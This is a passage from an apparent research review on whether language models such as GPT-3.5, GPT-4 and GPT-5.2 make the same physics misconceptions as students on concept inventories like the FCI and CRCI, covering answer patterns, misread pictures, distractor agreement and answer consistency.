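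Only the fourth belongs to the impetus group. The other three are classified as beliefs about how several influences combine, and the two kinds of belief lead to different predictions. If a moving puck carries a force that runs out gradually, a kick from the side should not make that force vanish, so the puck should keep some of its forward motion, at least for a while. Someone who thinks the last push alone determines the motion expects the forward motion to stop at once.

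Only a strange theory of impetus would produce both of GPT-3.5's answers. It had an instantaneous kick change the puck's direction permanently, but had the rocket return to its original course after a longer push from its engine. Kortemeyer's reading could explain the puck's path if the kick gave the puck a new impetus that replaced the old one. But the engine would then have given the rocket a new impetus too, and the rocket should have continued in that direction when the engine stopped.

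The three last-push answers might still reflect the same idea. Each of the four questions has one last-push option among its four wrong options, so a model choosing at random among the wrong options would pick the last-push one on at least three questions about 5% of the time. This is somewhat suggestive, but it is weaker evidence than it looks, because the pattern was noticed only after the run, among 12 wrong answers.

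GPT-3.5 gave different answers in other runs. When Wheeler and colleagues asked about the puck, ChatGPT added the two speeds in one answer and predicted a curved path in another. It did not treat the kick as cancelling the earlier motion in either answer. The model apparently had no consistent rule for what a sideways kick does.

### When the larger object pushes harder

Two more errors in Kortemeyer's run concern the sizes of forces. In one question, two students sit facing each other on office chairs, and the heavier one pushes the other away with his feet. GPT-3.5 answered that both exert a force but the heavier student exerts the larger one, a misconception called the dominance principle. In the other, a woman pushes a box across a floor at constant speed, and GPT-3.5 answered that her push must be greater than the total force resisting it.

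Both answers make one force too large, but only the first violates Newton's third law, which is about the forces two objects exert on each other. In the second, the woman's push and the resistance both act on the box. They are equal because the box is not accelerating, and if it were speeding up, her push would be larger. The mistake about the box is therefore consistent with ChatGPT's score of 88% on the third law in the other study.

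The mistake about the chairs is not a serious conflict either. If ChatGPT misses each of the four third-law questions 12% of the time, and the misses are independent, the chance of at least one in a run is

1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 0.40

So about two runs in five would contain such an error even if the model usually applied the law correctly.

West reports that before the course, nearly 75% of his students thought a truck exerts a greater force on a car in a collision than the car exerts on the truck. GPT-3.5 rarely expressed this belief. A likely reason is that the usual wording of Newton's third law, that every action has an equal and opposite reaction, nearly answers such questions, while no equally famous sentence describes the path of a kicked puck. ChatGPT cited the third law when Wheeler and colleagues asked about the truck and the car.

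### What happens when words replace the pictures?

GPT-3.5 could not process images, so the researchers in all three studies described the FCI's pictures in words. Of the test's 30 questions, 20 refer to a picture. West thought he could describe the pictures for 13 of these without changing the task much, but that the other seven might become easier, harder or otherwise different.

Describing a figure in words can give away the answer. If an option for the ball on the string were "tangential to the circle", a model could choose it because the phrase often appears near "circular motion". West used compass directions to prevent this, but acknowledged they might make the question harder than the original. Two other questions show the positions of moving blocks at equal intervals of time. A student can compare the blocks' speeds by looking at the gaps, but a written version has to give the positions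 as numbers, which turns the question into a calculation.

GPT-3.5 scored 65% without the seven difficult questions and 50% with them. In West's first paper, which left them out, it gave ten flawless explanations and five that reached the right answer with a minor error. The second paper reports the same split for the full test. These are probably the same answers, which would mean that GPT-3.5 got all seven added questions wrong. The median among 415 students at the end of West's course in 2018 was 56%, so whether GPT-3.5 did somewhat better or somewhat worse than a typical student depends on whether those questions are counted. GPT-4 got six of the seven right and scored above the 96th percentile with or without them.

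Comparing particular errors is harder than comparing scores. A student who finds a path natural when it is drawn as a smooth curve might reject it in a sentence about turning west. If a model chooses that option in the written version, the share of students who chose it in the original is only a rough guide to how human the mistake is. The low kinematics score covers questions about paths and positions that depend heavily on pictures, while the third-law questions require hardly any spatial information. So part of the gap between 88% and 23% may have come from the format and not from what ChatGPT had learned about physics.

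### Did GPT-4 believe in impetus?

Only two of GPT-4's answers in West's test were wrong, and neither was an impetus error. In the question about the moving blocks, it calculated everything correctly and then drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In the other question, the woman pushing the box doubles her push, and the box should keep speeding up because the push now exceeds the friction. GPT-4 answered that the box would speed up for a while and then move at a constant speed. In the FCI's table, this is the misconception that a force accelerates an object only up to some final speed. But the answer would be correct if air resistance mattered, and the question doesn't rule that out. When West told GPT-4 to ignore air resistance, it repeatedly chose the right option.

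In a later study, *Assessing AI's problem solving in physics*, Aldazharova, Issayeva and colleagues (2024) found many more errors, using a form of GPT-4 that could process images. They uploaded a picture of each question 40 times, each time in a new conversation. The correct answers in their chart add up to 686 out of 1,200, or 57%, compared with 93% in West's test. The results differ most on the questions whose pictures West found hard to describe in words.

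| Type of question | Questions | GPT-4 with written descriptions (West) | GPT-4 with images (Aldazharova and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No picture | 10 | 9 right | 75% right |
| Picture that West could describe easily | 13 | 13 right | 68% right |
| Picture that West found hard to describe | 7 | 6 right | 12% right |

GPT-4 often misread the pictures while getting the physics right. It chose the wrong answer to the question about the ball on a string in all 40 runs, although each time it correctly explained that the ball would move in a straight line tangent to the circle. For the ball leaving a curved channel, it sometimes described a curved path in the picture as straight. In other runs it failed to account for the table under the ball and predicted that gravity would bend the path.

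These results also affect how to interpret Kortemeyer's answer letters. When asked where the rocket goes after its engine stops, GPT-4 chose the original direction in 22 of 40 runs. Of Kortemeyer's four answers, this is the only one that the FCI's table assigns to impetus, but Aldazharova and colleagues judged GPT-4's reasoning to be correct each time. In another run, GPT-4 explained that the rocket would follow a parabola with its engine on, but chose the straight path, as GPT-3.5 had done. Although GPT-3.5 worked from written descriptions and could not have misread a picture in this way, the example shows that an answer letter reveals little about the reasoning behind it.

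Aldazharova and colleagues did find explicit statements of the impetus belief in GPT-4's answers. One question asks which forces act on a tennis ball, hit against a strong wind, after it has left the racquet. The correct answer is gravity and the force of the air. GPT-4 got this right in only 5 of 40 runs. In several others, it wrote that the force of the hit continues to act on the ball until other forces cancel it. Many of the students whom Halloun and Hestenes interviewed would have agreed. GPT-4 also wrote that inertia was a force pushing a ball along a frictionless channel, and that the force of a kick was still acting on a puck after the kick.

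If these statements came from a general theory, similar errors should appear wherever an object moves without anything pushing it forward. Five FCI questions ask which forces act on a moving object and include among the options a nonexistent force in the direction of motion.

| Moving object | Correct answers out of 40 |
|---|---|
| Steel ball thrown straight up | 40 |
| Boy swinging on a rope | 40 |
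| Ball in a frictionless curved channel | 18 |
| Hockey puck after the kick | 14 |
| Tennis ball after the hit, in a strong wind | 5 |

A model that applied an impetus theory consistently would have failed the first two questions as well. The ball thrown upwards is a classic test of this belief, and 38% of West's students chose an answer with an upward force even after the course. GPT-4 never chose such an answer in 40 attempts. GPT-3.5 had also answered correctly in West's test, with the explanation that nothing propels the ball once it has left the hand. Impetus also does not explain all the errors on the other three questions. In five answers about the puck, for example, GPT-4 wrote that a frictionless surface exerts no upward force.

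This resembles diSessa's account of human intuition. It could also reflect how often textbooks explain each example, since a ball thrown upwards is a standard exercise, unlike a tennis shot in a strong wind. Either way, GPT-4 made the impetus error in some situations without having a general impetus theory.

GPT-4 made other recognisable errors too. It was right in only 7 of 40 runs on a question about an empty office chair on a floor. Aldazharova and colleagues quote an answer in which the air exerts a net downward force on the chair, which some students also believe. On the question where the woman doubles her push on the box, GPT-4 was right in 11 runs. The researchers regard the idea that friction grows with speed as its most obvious conceptual mistake. This may be the error West explained as a hidden assumption about air resistance, because in both cases GPT-4's answers had the resistance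 grow until it balanced the push. That is realistic for air but not for ordinary sliding friction.

Misread pictures explain much of the difference between 57% and 93%, but not the different results on the tennis ball and chair questions, which have no pictures. West used both questions word for word, and GPT-4 answered them correctly. The two studies may have tested different versions of the model. Aldazharova and colleagues say they used the version released on 14 March 2023, but West noted that April that the public could not yet use GPT-4 with images, so Aldazharova and colleagues may have used a later version under the same name. GPT-4 may also have handled an image of a question's text differently from the text itself. Testing this would have required giving the same version the tennis question in both forms.

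GPT-4 might also have done well in West's test because it had seen the FCI before. To check for this, West searched the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplied much of the training text for such models. The index did not include the sites he thought most likely to contain solutions, and many online copies of the FCI were scanned images that a text-gathering program could not read. The check did not cover GPT-4's other training data, which OpenAI had not disclosed. A stronger check is to ask new questions with the same physics, and *Whither A.I. Tutors in Physics?*, by Reid and Galloway, added such questions to a replication of earlier work.

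## Do models choose the same wrong answers as students?

A 30-question test yields too few errors to show whether a model tends to choose the same wrong answers as students. When West tested GPT-4, it gave only two wrong answers. Liu and colleagues, who introduced the alignment score, used 3,202 four-option questions, 636 of them in physics, with records of how many students had chosen each option. They tested ten freely available models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

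The researchers tested whether a model gives more probability to the wrong options that more students choose, and whether its wrong answers match the wrong option students choose most often. They measured each model's preferences in two formats. The letter format compared the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D, while the text format compared the probabilities it gave to the full wording of each option.

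| Measure | By letter | By full text | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest Qwen model: errors that fell on the students' favourite | 51.6% | 39.0% | 33.3% |
| Largest Qwen model: errors that fell on the students' favourite | 59.3% | 42.6% | 33.3% |
| Correlation with student choices, all models | 0.28 to 0.37 | 0.13 to 0.18 | 0 |

With letters, the largest model made 435 errors, so its 59.3% has a margin of error of about five percentage points and is too far above 33.3% to be luck. The correlations are modest, though. Squaring them shows that a model's probabilities account for 8 to 14% of the variation in student choices with letters and 2 to 3% with text.

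The chance figure also assumes that all three distractors are plausible. Suppose one is so implausible that neither students nor models ever choose it. A model that picks at random between the other two will match the students' most common wrong answer half the time, without sharing any of their misconceptions. If most questions were like that, the smallest model's 51.6% would be close to chance, and only the larger models would show a real preference for the students' wrong answers. A better baseline would be the score of a test-taker who knows nothing about the subject but can rule out implausible options.

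### Why do the two formats disagree?

The smallest Qwen model's agreement with students is 18 points above chance when scored by answer letter and 6 points above when scored by the full text of the options. For the largest model, the figures are 26 and 9. Scoring the text instead of the letters therefore removes about two-thirds of the apparent agreement.

One explanation is that a good distractor attracts anyone who compares the options. Take a question about the horizontal forces on a curling stone after release, with these four options:

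- friction, backwards
- the force of the hand, forwards
- friction, backwards, and the force of the hand, forwards
- the Earth's magnetism, northwards

Friction and the hand each appear twice, and the third option includes both, so it might look like the complete answer even to someone who had never thought about moving stones. It is also the impetus answer. A student might choose it because he believes in impetus, while a model might choose it because of how the options overlap. These choices would count as agreement in the letter format, which gives the model all the options at once. In the text format, each option's score depends much more on its own wording.

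Options do contain usable cues of this kind. In *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026) measured how prominent each option's concepts are in Wikipedia, without looking at the question. Always picking the most prominent option beat guessing by up to 9 percentage points on exam questions in biopsychology, immunopharmacology and general science. They also cite earlier work where language models scored above chance when they saw only the options. Both findings concern correct answers, but similar cues could make one distractor more attractive than another.

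The text format has its own problems, because the probability of a sentence depends on its length and phrasing as well as on what it claims. A model might readily continue a conversation about a thrown ball with "it still has the force of the throw in it" and yet give little probability to a distractor that reads "a steadily decreasing force in the direction of motion". Low agreement in this format may therefore mean that the measure is noisy. The letter format is also closer to what the students did, since they also compared four options.

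A simple control, giving a model the options without the question, would help decide between these explanations. If the model still picked the students' most common wrong answer nearly as often, most of the agreement would come from how the options were written. If the agreement fell to chance, the model would have to be using the question, which would make a shared misconception more plausible.

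### Do larger models err more like students?

The share of errors that match the students' most common wrong answer rises from 51.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 59.3% in the largest. This could mean that larger models have absorbed more of how people think, or only that they get different questions wrong. When answering with letters, the smallest model made 1,781 errors and the largest 435, so the two percentages describe very different sets of questions. A larger model stops making the easy mistakes first. If the questions it still gets wrong are mostly those with an especially tempting distractor, the percentage will rise even if the model errs in the same way as before.

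The table shows how this could happen, using real error totals but an invented split into two kinds of question. Both models choose the students' most common wrong answer in 70% of their errors on questions with a tempting distractor and in 40% of their errors on the rest.

| Kind of question | Smallest model: errors | On the favourite | Largest model: errors | On the favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
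| One tempting distractor | 689 | 482 | 280 | 196 |
| No tempting distractor | 1,092 | 437 | 155 | 62 |
| All | 1,781 | 919 (51.6%) | 435 | 258 (59.3%) |

The invented numbers reproduce both percentages that Liu and colleagues report. For this to happen, errors have to fall by 59% on questions with a tempting distractor and by 86% on the others, a difference that is large but not absurd.

People show a similar pattern. *Using the Conceptual Survey of Electricity and Magnetism to investigate progression* (2023) compared beginners and advanced physics students on a concept inventory about charges, fields and currents. On most questions, the two groups had the same most common wrong answer, but fewer advanced students chose it. A few distractors were just as popular with advanced students. For example, 34% of the beginners and 37% of the advanced students answered that a charge released in a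 uniform electric field has constant potential energy. On the hardest question, even graduate students chose the correct answer and the most popular distractor about as often as beginners did. Distractors like these make up a growing share of students' errors as they learn.

To separate the two explanations, a researcher could compare two models only on questions that both get wrong. In the invented example, the smallest and largest models would each choose the favourite on 59.3% of those questions. If the smallest model chose it less often than the largest, that would be evidence that larger models really err more like students. This comparison would still leave out every question that the larger model answers correctly. The researcher could avoid this problem by using all 3,202 questions. A model gives some probability to each distractor even when it picks the right answer, so the researcher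 could rescale those three probabilities to add up to 100% and check whether they move closer to the students' choices as models grow.

The correlations that Liu and colleagues report come close to this second test, because they concern probabilities and do not require the model to be wrong. With letters, they stay between 0.28 and 0.37, although the largest model has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest. Similarity may therefore grow with model size, but not by much. The alignment score doesn't rise steadily either. It is 0.803 for the Qwen model with 14 billion parameters and 0.783 for the one with 72 billion. Selection seems more likely to explain most of the rise, though nobody appears to have published the matched comparison that would settle it.

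### What have other comparisons found?

*Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank, 2025) reached a more negative conclusion. The researchers gave 18 open models, also between 0.5 and 72 billion parameters, 1,053 questions on reading, US history and economics. About half came from the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a US government testing programme, and the rest from Cambridge reading tests for learners of English. Language models often favour an option because of its position, so the researchers asked each question four times, with every option appearing once in each position, and averaged the results. They then set each model's temperature to the value that brought its answers closest to the students'.

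Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that gives the correct answer the same probability on every question and divides the rest equally among the distractors. A model that could predict which distractors tempt people should beat this baseline easily. Only a few of the largest models beat it by a statistically significant margin, and only on the easiest of the Cambridge sets. The researchers concluded that models, especially large ones, are good at finding the correct answer but bad at predicting which wrong answers will distract people.

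The second half of that conclusion goes further than the test allows. They measured the distance between the answers of models and students with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. It takes in all four options, including the correct one. Suppose 50% of students answer a question correctly and the others split 30%, 15% and 5% over the distractors. A model that gives 80% to the correct answer and 12%, 6% and 2% to the distractors has their relative popularity exactly right. Its divergence from the students is

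0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.12) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.06) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.02) ≈ 0.22

If the baseline happens to assign 50% to the correct answer, and so 16.7% to each distractor, its divergence is only about 0.10. The model does worse because its probability for the correct answer doesn't match how hard the question was for students. The temperature adjustment corrects a model's overall confidence across a set of questions but can't correct it for each one.

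This may be why a later study of the Cambridge questions looks more favourable. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 42 proprietary and open models on 502 questions and found a correlation of 0.315 between the distractor choices of models and people. This is in the middle of the range that Liu and colleagues found with letters, although Chen, Li and colleagues used different questions and many more models. The result suggests that models have a modest tendency to prefer the same distractors as people, and that this tendency is not confined to one dataset.

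Chen and colleagues also examined how the choice of each wrong answer relates to ability. Some wrong answers attract mainly weak test-takers, while others attract strong ones nearly as often. On this measure, the correlation between models and people was only 0.086. So the models reproduce some of the overall popularity of wrong answers but almost none of the relationship between those answers and ability. If the models had the same misconceptions as beginners and lost them in the same order, this correlation should be much higher.

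In two studies of school mathematics, models had to predict students' errors, which is a different task from making errors of their own. In *Take Out Your Calculators* (Acquaye, Huang and colleagues, 2026), ten open models played students of different abilities on 631 NAEP questions. The simulated classes predicted fairly well which questions are hard, with correlations of up to 0.82 with real results. But their most common wrong answer matched the real students' on only about 31 to 47% of questions. Chance is 33% for four-option questions, which have three wrong answers, so the lowest results are no better than guessing. The paper puts chance at 25% and calls the results modestly above it.

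Worden, Heffernan and colleagues (2026), in *FoundationalASSIST*, asked models directly which distractor students choose most often, using records from an online mathematics platform. The best result was 47.9%, against 35.8% for random choice. When asked which distractor students choose least often, the models fell 15 points below chance. The lowest score in these distractor tasks, 20.5%, came from a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. Evidently, a model can be good at mathematics without knowing which wrong answers tempt students. A model could also describe the impetus belief perfectly, as a physics teacher can, and never make the error itself.

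### What does this say about physics?

Liu and colleagues pool all subjects in their main results, and physics makes up only a fifth of their questions. Suppose it also accounts for a fifth of the largest Qwen model's 435 errors, or 87. The model's overall rate of choosing the students' most common wrong answer, 59.3%, could then come from a rate of one third in physics and 66% in other subjects, or from 80% in physics and 54% elsewhere. The pooled result is therefore compatible with either no agreement in physics or very strong agreement. Eighty-seven errors would be enough to distinguish these cases, so a table by subject would be informative even for the largest model.

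Physics may differ from other subjects. Its wrong options often express misconceptions that people discuss outside school, which should make models and students agree more often. But a physics question may also involve a calculation, and two test-takers can reach the same wrong number through unrelated mistakes. Säuberli and colleagues found that the match between which questions were hard for models and which were hard for people varied considerably by subject and was closest in reading, so results from one subject are a poor guide to another.

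Even if a model and students often chose the same wrong answers in physics, that wouldn't show that the model has a naive theory, because the matching answers could come from unrelated beliefs. To look for a theory, researchers would have to label each distractor in the 636 physics questions with the misconception behind it, as the developers of the FCI did for theirs. They would then have to check whether the model's errors share a label more often than expected from the distractors' popularity.

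*Multilingual Performance of a Multimodal Artificial Intelligence System* (2025) reports a test of OpenAI's GPT-4o on about 50 concept inventories, covering subjects from mechanics and heat to astronomy and quantum physics. The English versions alone contained 1,498 questions, each submitted three times. GPT-4o's wrong answers were somewhat consistent, but the researchers left the comparison with students' wrong answers to later research. That comparison could be made for many of the inventories, because physics educators have already published which wrong answers students prefer. Where researchers have compared models and students on physics alone, they have found less agreement. Tufino and colleagues compared chatbots' answers on the CRCI with those of 267 first-year students and found that the chatbots made stable errors that few of the students had made.

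## What do newer models get wrong on a physics test they have not seen?

Contamination is the presence of a test's questions or answers in a model's training data. It is a particular worry with the FCI because people have posted its questions and answer key online, despite teachers' efforts to keep them private. A model that has memorised the key can score well without being able to solve a new problem. Contamination can also affect which wrong answers a model gives. Researchers have published the wrong answers students prefer, so a model might have learned them from papers about the test. If so, its agreement with students would be poor evidence of a shared misconception.

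Tufino and colleagues avoided this problem by testing chatbots on the CRCI before its questions were public. Three of the researchers had helped to develop the test at the University of Trento in Italy. The team collected the chatbots' answers between 20 December 2025 and 10 January 2026. *A diagnostic multiple-choice questionnaire on student misconceptions about relativity in classical mechanics* (Zamboni, Marzari and colleagues, 2026) introduced the test in a journal in early 2026, after the chatbots' training data cutoff. *An inventory on the principle of relativity and the principle of equivalence* (Salmoiraghi, Marzari and colleagues, 2025) had already described a 22-question version for a conference in June 2025, but its abstract contains no questions.

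The CRCI will not remain an unseen test, because published papers now reproduce some of its questions and PhysPort's *Classical Relativity Concept Inventory (CRCI)* page offers the full test to high-school and college teachers. A high score from a later model will be harder to interpret. Even in December 2025, only the questions were new, since the physics behind them is in ordinary textbooks.

### High averages and complete failures

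The CRCI asks how the same motion looks from different frames of reference, such as a riverbank or a moving train. Tufino and colleagues submitted a screenshot of each question, translated into English, 30 times to each of three chatbots. These chatbots were widely available at the time but have since been superseded. The 267 first-year physics students had answered the Italian original on paper after instruction.

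| Test-taker | Average score | Questions right in every run | Questions right in under half of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97% | 17 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89% | 16 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning off | 73% | 10 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2, medium reasoning | 85% | 11 | 2 |
| GPT-5.2, high reasoning | 86% | 11 | 2 |
| Students | 62% | – | – |

The reasoning setting determines how much intermediate reasoning a model produces before it answers. Google's two models ran on their default setting, high. The researchers turned GPT-5.2's reasoning off for the main comparison because OpenAI's interface does not let users fix the temperature when reasoning is on. The gap between 97% and 73% therefore does not fairly measure which company's model knows more physics.

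The errors were also spread unevenly across the questions, which the averages don't show. All three chatbots were right nearly every time on 11 of the 21 questions, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning was right in 10% of runs or fewer on four others. The questions it did worst on were mostly not the ones students found hardest. Only 30% of the students got question 11 right, while every chatbot got it right in every run. On a question about a drone and a boat, 84% of the students were right and GPT-5.2 never was. Across all 21 questions, the correlation between its scores and the students' was 0.23, which is too weak to distinguish from zero with so few questions.

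### Misread pictures, wrong physics and wrong letters

To find out where the errors came from, Tufino and colleagues separately coded each chatbot's description of the picture, its physics and the letter it chose. A wrong description is a visual error, wrong physics is a reasoning error, and a letter that does not follow from what the chatbot wrote is a coordination error.

The scheme comes from Giulia Polverini and Bor Gregorcic at Uppsala University, who had separated visual errors from reasoning errors in ChatGPT's answers about motion graphs. Polverini, Melin and colleagues (2024), in *Performance of ChatGPT on tasks involving physics visual representations*, added coordination errors when they tested GPT-4o on a concept inventory about electricity and magnetism. GPT-4o often described a picture correctly, stated the correct rule and still drew the wrong conclusion. It had the most difficulty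 with the right-hand rule, which physicists use to find the direction of a magnetic force by pointing the fingers, palm and thumb along the quantities involved. When GPT-4o stated the rule for the force on a moving charge or a wire, it was correct 95% of the time, but it misapplied the rule in 70% of those cases.

Polverini and colleagues called this a coordination error. Tufino and colleagues used the term only when the letter did not follow from the reasoning, so the two studies' rates of coordination errors are not comparable. Polverini and colleagues counted mismatched letters separately and found them in 11% of GPT-4o's responses, mostly because the model attached the wrong label to the answer it had described.

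Most errors on the CRCI were visual, including all of Gemini 3 Flash's. GPT-5.2 made all three kinds of error, but its reasoning errors were concentrated on a few questions. Two researchers independently coded 180 of GPT-5.2's responses and disagreed about only two. One of the researchers then coded the rest.

The researchers also coded the correct responses, and some of these were correct by luck. Two questions ask about the surface of water in a container on a slope. If the container slides without friction, the surface settles parallel to the slope. With friction, it lies somewhere between parallel and horizontal, at an angle to the horizontal of

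θ − arctan μ

where *θ* is the angle of the slope and *μ* the coefficient of friction. On a 30-degree slope with a coefficient of 0.3, the surface would tilt by about 13 degrees. GPT-5.2 got the question with friction right once in 30 runs. In that run it reasoned that the surface would be steeper than the slope, which is impossible, and it chose the correct option only because it had also misread the picture. On the question without friction, both Gemini models were right in all 30 runs, although Flash misdescribed the picture in 23 of them and Pro in 25. Their mistakes concerned one of the wrong options and did no harm.

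### The drone and the boat

In the question that GPT-5.2 always got wrong, Roberto sits on a bridge while Alice passes on a boat moving at constant speed along the river. As she passes, a drone takes off from one bank and flies at constant speed to a point on the other bank. Is the drone's speed greater for Alice than for Roberto, smaller, the same, or impossible to tell without knowing the speeds?

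In the drawing, the drone flies straight across the river, at right angles to the boat. To find its velocity relative to Alice, one subtracts the boat's velocity from the drone's. If the drone flies at 4 metres per second and the boat moves at 3, the drone's speed for Alice is

√(4² + 3²) = 5 metres per second

The boat's motion adds a sideways component to the drone's motion without reducing the rest of it, so the drone is faster for Alice whatever the two speeds are.

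GPT-5.2 treated the drone's path as diagonal, with part of its motion along the river. Suppose the drone moves at 4 metres per second across the river and 3 along it, in the boat's direction, so its speed relative to Roberto is 5. If the boat also moves at 3, the motion along the river cancels and the drone's speed relative to Alice is 4, lower than its speed relative to Roberto. If the boat moves at 8, the drone falls behind at 5 metres per second while crossing at 4, so its speed relative to Alice is about 6.4, higher than its speed relative to Roberto. The answer for a diagonal path therefore depends on the speeds, and GPT-5.2 chose that option in all 30 runs.

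This wrong answer was perfectly consistent, but it reflected no false belief about motion. The drawing shows the river in perspective, which makes a path at right angles to the banks look slanted on the page. Gemini 3 Pro made the same mistake in most of its runs, and Flash made it occasionally. Describing the right angle in words would have directly tested whether the drawing caused the error, but the researchers did not try this.

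### The falling pendulum

GPT-5.2's errors on another question were about physics. It concerns a pendulum in free fall, with its weight on a rigid rod, and the path of the weight as seen by an observer who falls with it. For that observer gravity seems to vanish, as it does for astronauts in orbit. If the weight was swinging when the fall began, it is still moving, and the rod still holds it at a fixed distance from the pivot. The rod's pull is at right angles to the motion, so it bends the path without changing the speed, and the weight goes round in a circle at constant speed. The force this requires is

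F = mv²/r

where *m* is the mass of the weight, *v* its speed and *r* the length of the rod. The formula does not contain gravity.

GPT-5.2 explained this correctly in 18 of its 30 runs. In the other 12, it wrote that the inward acceleration "cannot be sustained" and concluded that the weight would move in a straight line. It then chose "parabolic motion" as the closest description, which does not follow even from its mistaken reasoning. Tufino and colleagues coded these responses as both reasoning and coordination errors.

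The students also found this question difficult, and only 31% got it right. But their most common wrong answer was different.

### What "comoving" meant

GPT-5.2's error on the "comoving" question, described earlier, also began with a definition and led to bad physics. The question is about an object's acceleration in a frame fixed to the object, where the object never moves and so has zero acceleration. GPT-5.2 often took "comoving" to mean a frame that matches the object's velocity at only one instant. The object is at rest in that frame for a moment but then picks up speed, so its acceleration is not zero.

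GPT-5.2 still made errors after the researchers changed the word to "attached". In some of them, it confused the acceleration in the attached frame with the acceleration measured from the ground. Both Gemini models answered correctly with either word.

Tufino and colleagues tried the new wording only after they had seen the errors, and they used it in their main results. With the original word, GPT-5.2's average would have been about 70% instead of 73%. The mistranslation also casts some doubt on the comparison with students, who never saw the English text. Another, less conspicuous translation error could have changed how attractive some of the wrong answer choices were.

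### Few of the students' favourite mistakes

For each question, Tufino and colleagues published the most common wrong answer from each chatbot and from the students. GPT-5.2 without reasoning made errors on 11 questions. The percentages below are out of all its runs or all students.

| Question | GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer | Students' most common wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (acceleration in an attached frame) | B, 20% | B, 13% |
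| 2 | D, 23% | A, 15% |
| 4 (drone and boat) | C, 100% | B, 9% |
| 6 (apple seen from a train) | B, 13% | B, 43% |
| 10 | A, 17% | A, 12% |
| 13 | B, 3% | B, 24% |
| 15 (water, no friction) | E, 93% | A, 30% |
| 16 (water, with friction) | A, 70% | C, 24% |
| 17 (falling pendulum) | B, 40% | A, 27% |
| 20 | B, 47% | A, 42% |
| 21 (orbital motion) | D, 57% | A, 10% |

In this table, GPT-5.2's most common wrong answer matches the students' on four of the 11 questions. If each question has three or four wrong options, random choice would produce about three or four matches, so this is not evidence that the model and the students make similar mistakes. GPT-5.2 chose the shared answer in at most 20% of its runs on each of those four questions, and chose its most common wrong answer in more than 20% of its runs on each of the other seven.

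Counting individual errors makes the agreement look even weaker. The published scores imply that GPT-5.2 gave 168 wrong answers in its 630 attempts. Between 16 and 37 of these (10 to 22%) were the wrong answer students chose most often, while choosing at random among the wrong answers would give 25 to 33%. But four questions account for two-thirds of the errors, so misreading a single picture can change this percentage a lot.

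Models from different companies sometimes chose the same answer where students chose another. On question 20, Gemini 3 Pro chose B in 87% of runs and GPT-5.2 in 47%, while nearly all the students who got it wrong chose A. The two models also chose the same answer most often on the drone question. These errors seem to come from how such models process pictures. Polverini and colleagues at Uppsala had noticed a similar problem with GPT-4o, which often could not tell whether one marked point was left or right of another. As physics teachers, they considered this mistake very unlike a student's.

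The apple question is the best candidate for a shared mistake. It asks how a falling apple moves for a passenger on an accelerating train. If the train sets off from rest just as the apple drops, after a time *t* the apple has moved backwards by ½*at*² and downwards by ½*gt*², where *a* is the train's acceleration. The ratio of the two distances is constant, so the path is a straight slanting line. In one run GPT-5.2 derived this correctly, then wrote that the apple was a projectile and must therefore follow a parabola. All four of its errors were option B, which is presumably the parabola and which 43% of the students chose. Students and model may both have treated the apple like a ball thrown in a textbook problem. But GPT-5.2 made this mistake in only four of 30 runs, and no obvious rule connects it with the model's mistakes about the pendulum or the attached frame.

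### Is a model more consistent than a person?

The Liu results suggested a modest overlap between the wrong answers of models and students. Tufino and colleagues found little overlap on the CRCI. They also argue that a chatbot's wrong answers tend to concentrate on one distractor, while students' wrong answers are spread over several. They tested this with response entropy, which is zero when all answers are the same, and found that each chatbot's answers were significantly more concentrated than the students'.

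The scores alone explain part of this result. The researchers calculated entropy over all answers, including the correct ones, so a chatbot that is always right has an entropy of zero. Gemini 3 Flash was always right on 17 questions, so its low entropy on those questions is not evidence of how it errs.

The published table allows a rough check of the claim, using only wrong answers. On the 11 questions that GPT-5.2 sometimes missed, about 90% of its wrong answers, on average, were the same option. The figure for students on the same questions was about 64%. The claim therefore holds for GPT-5.2 on average, but on question 20 the students' errors were more concentrated, with 89% on one option compared with 52% for GPT-5.2.

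A more serious objection is that the comparison sets 30 answers from one model against one answer from each of 267 people. Those people can disagree with one another even if each of them would always give the same answer. Tufino and colleagues acknowledge this difference and treat the comparison as exploratory. Testing whether a model is unusually consistent would require asking the same student the same question more than once.

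Lasry, Rosenfield and colleagues (2011), in *The puzzling reliability of the Force Concept Inventory*, gave the FCI to 100 students at a Montreal college twice within a week, with no teaching of mechanics in between. The average score rose only from 46.9% to 48.5%, but the students changed 31% of their answers. They repeated 82% of their correct answers and 57% of their wrong ones. Davenport (2008), in *The Reliability of the Force and Motion Conceptual Evaluation*, similarly found that students who retook another mechanics test after four weeks gave the same answer to only about 60% of the questions.

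The same calculation works for GPT-5.2. On the pendulum question, it gave the same wrong answer in 12 of 30 runs, so each of those runs matches 11 of the other 29. On the drone question, all 30 runs gave the same wrong answer. Averaging over all 168 wrong answers gives the figures in the right-hand column. Two of them are ranges because the published table lists only the most common wrong answer to each question.

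| After a wrong answer, the next answer is | Students on the FCI (Lasry and colleagues) | GPT-5.2 on the CRCI, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| The same wrong answer | 57% | 57 to 61% |
| A different wrong answer | 24% | 15 to 18% |
| The correct answer | 19% | 25% |

By this measure, GPT-5.2 was about as likely as a student to repeat a mistake. When a Trento student gave a wrong answer on the CRCI, a randomly chosen classmate would have given the same wrong answer at most about 28% of the time. Most of the apparent difference between the model and the students therefore probably comes from asking one test-taker repeatedly rather than asking many different ones.

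The comparison is rough because it involves two different tests and a single model. Students may also remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent, while a chatbot in a new conversation cannot. The average also hides large differences between questions. On two questions, GPT-5.2 gave the same wrong answer in at least 28 of 30 runs, while its answers varied on most of the others. Lasry and colleagues do not report whether individual students repeat the same wrong answer this consistently.

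### What more reasoning fixes

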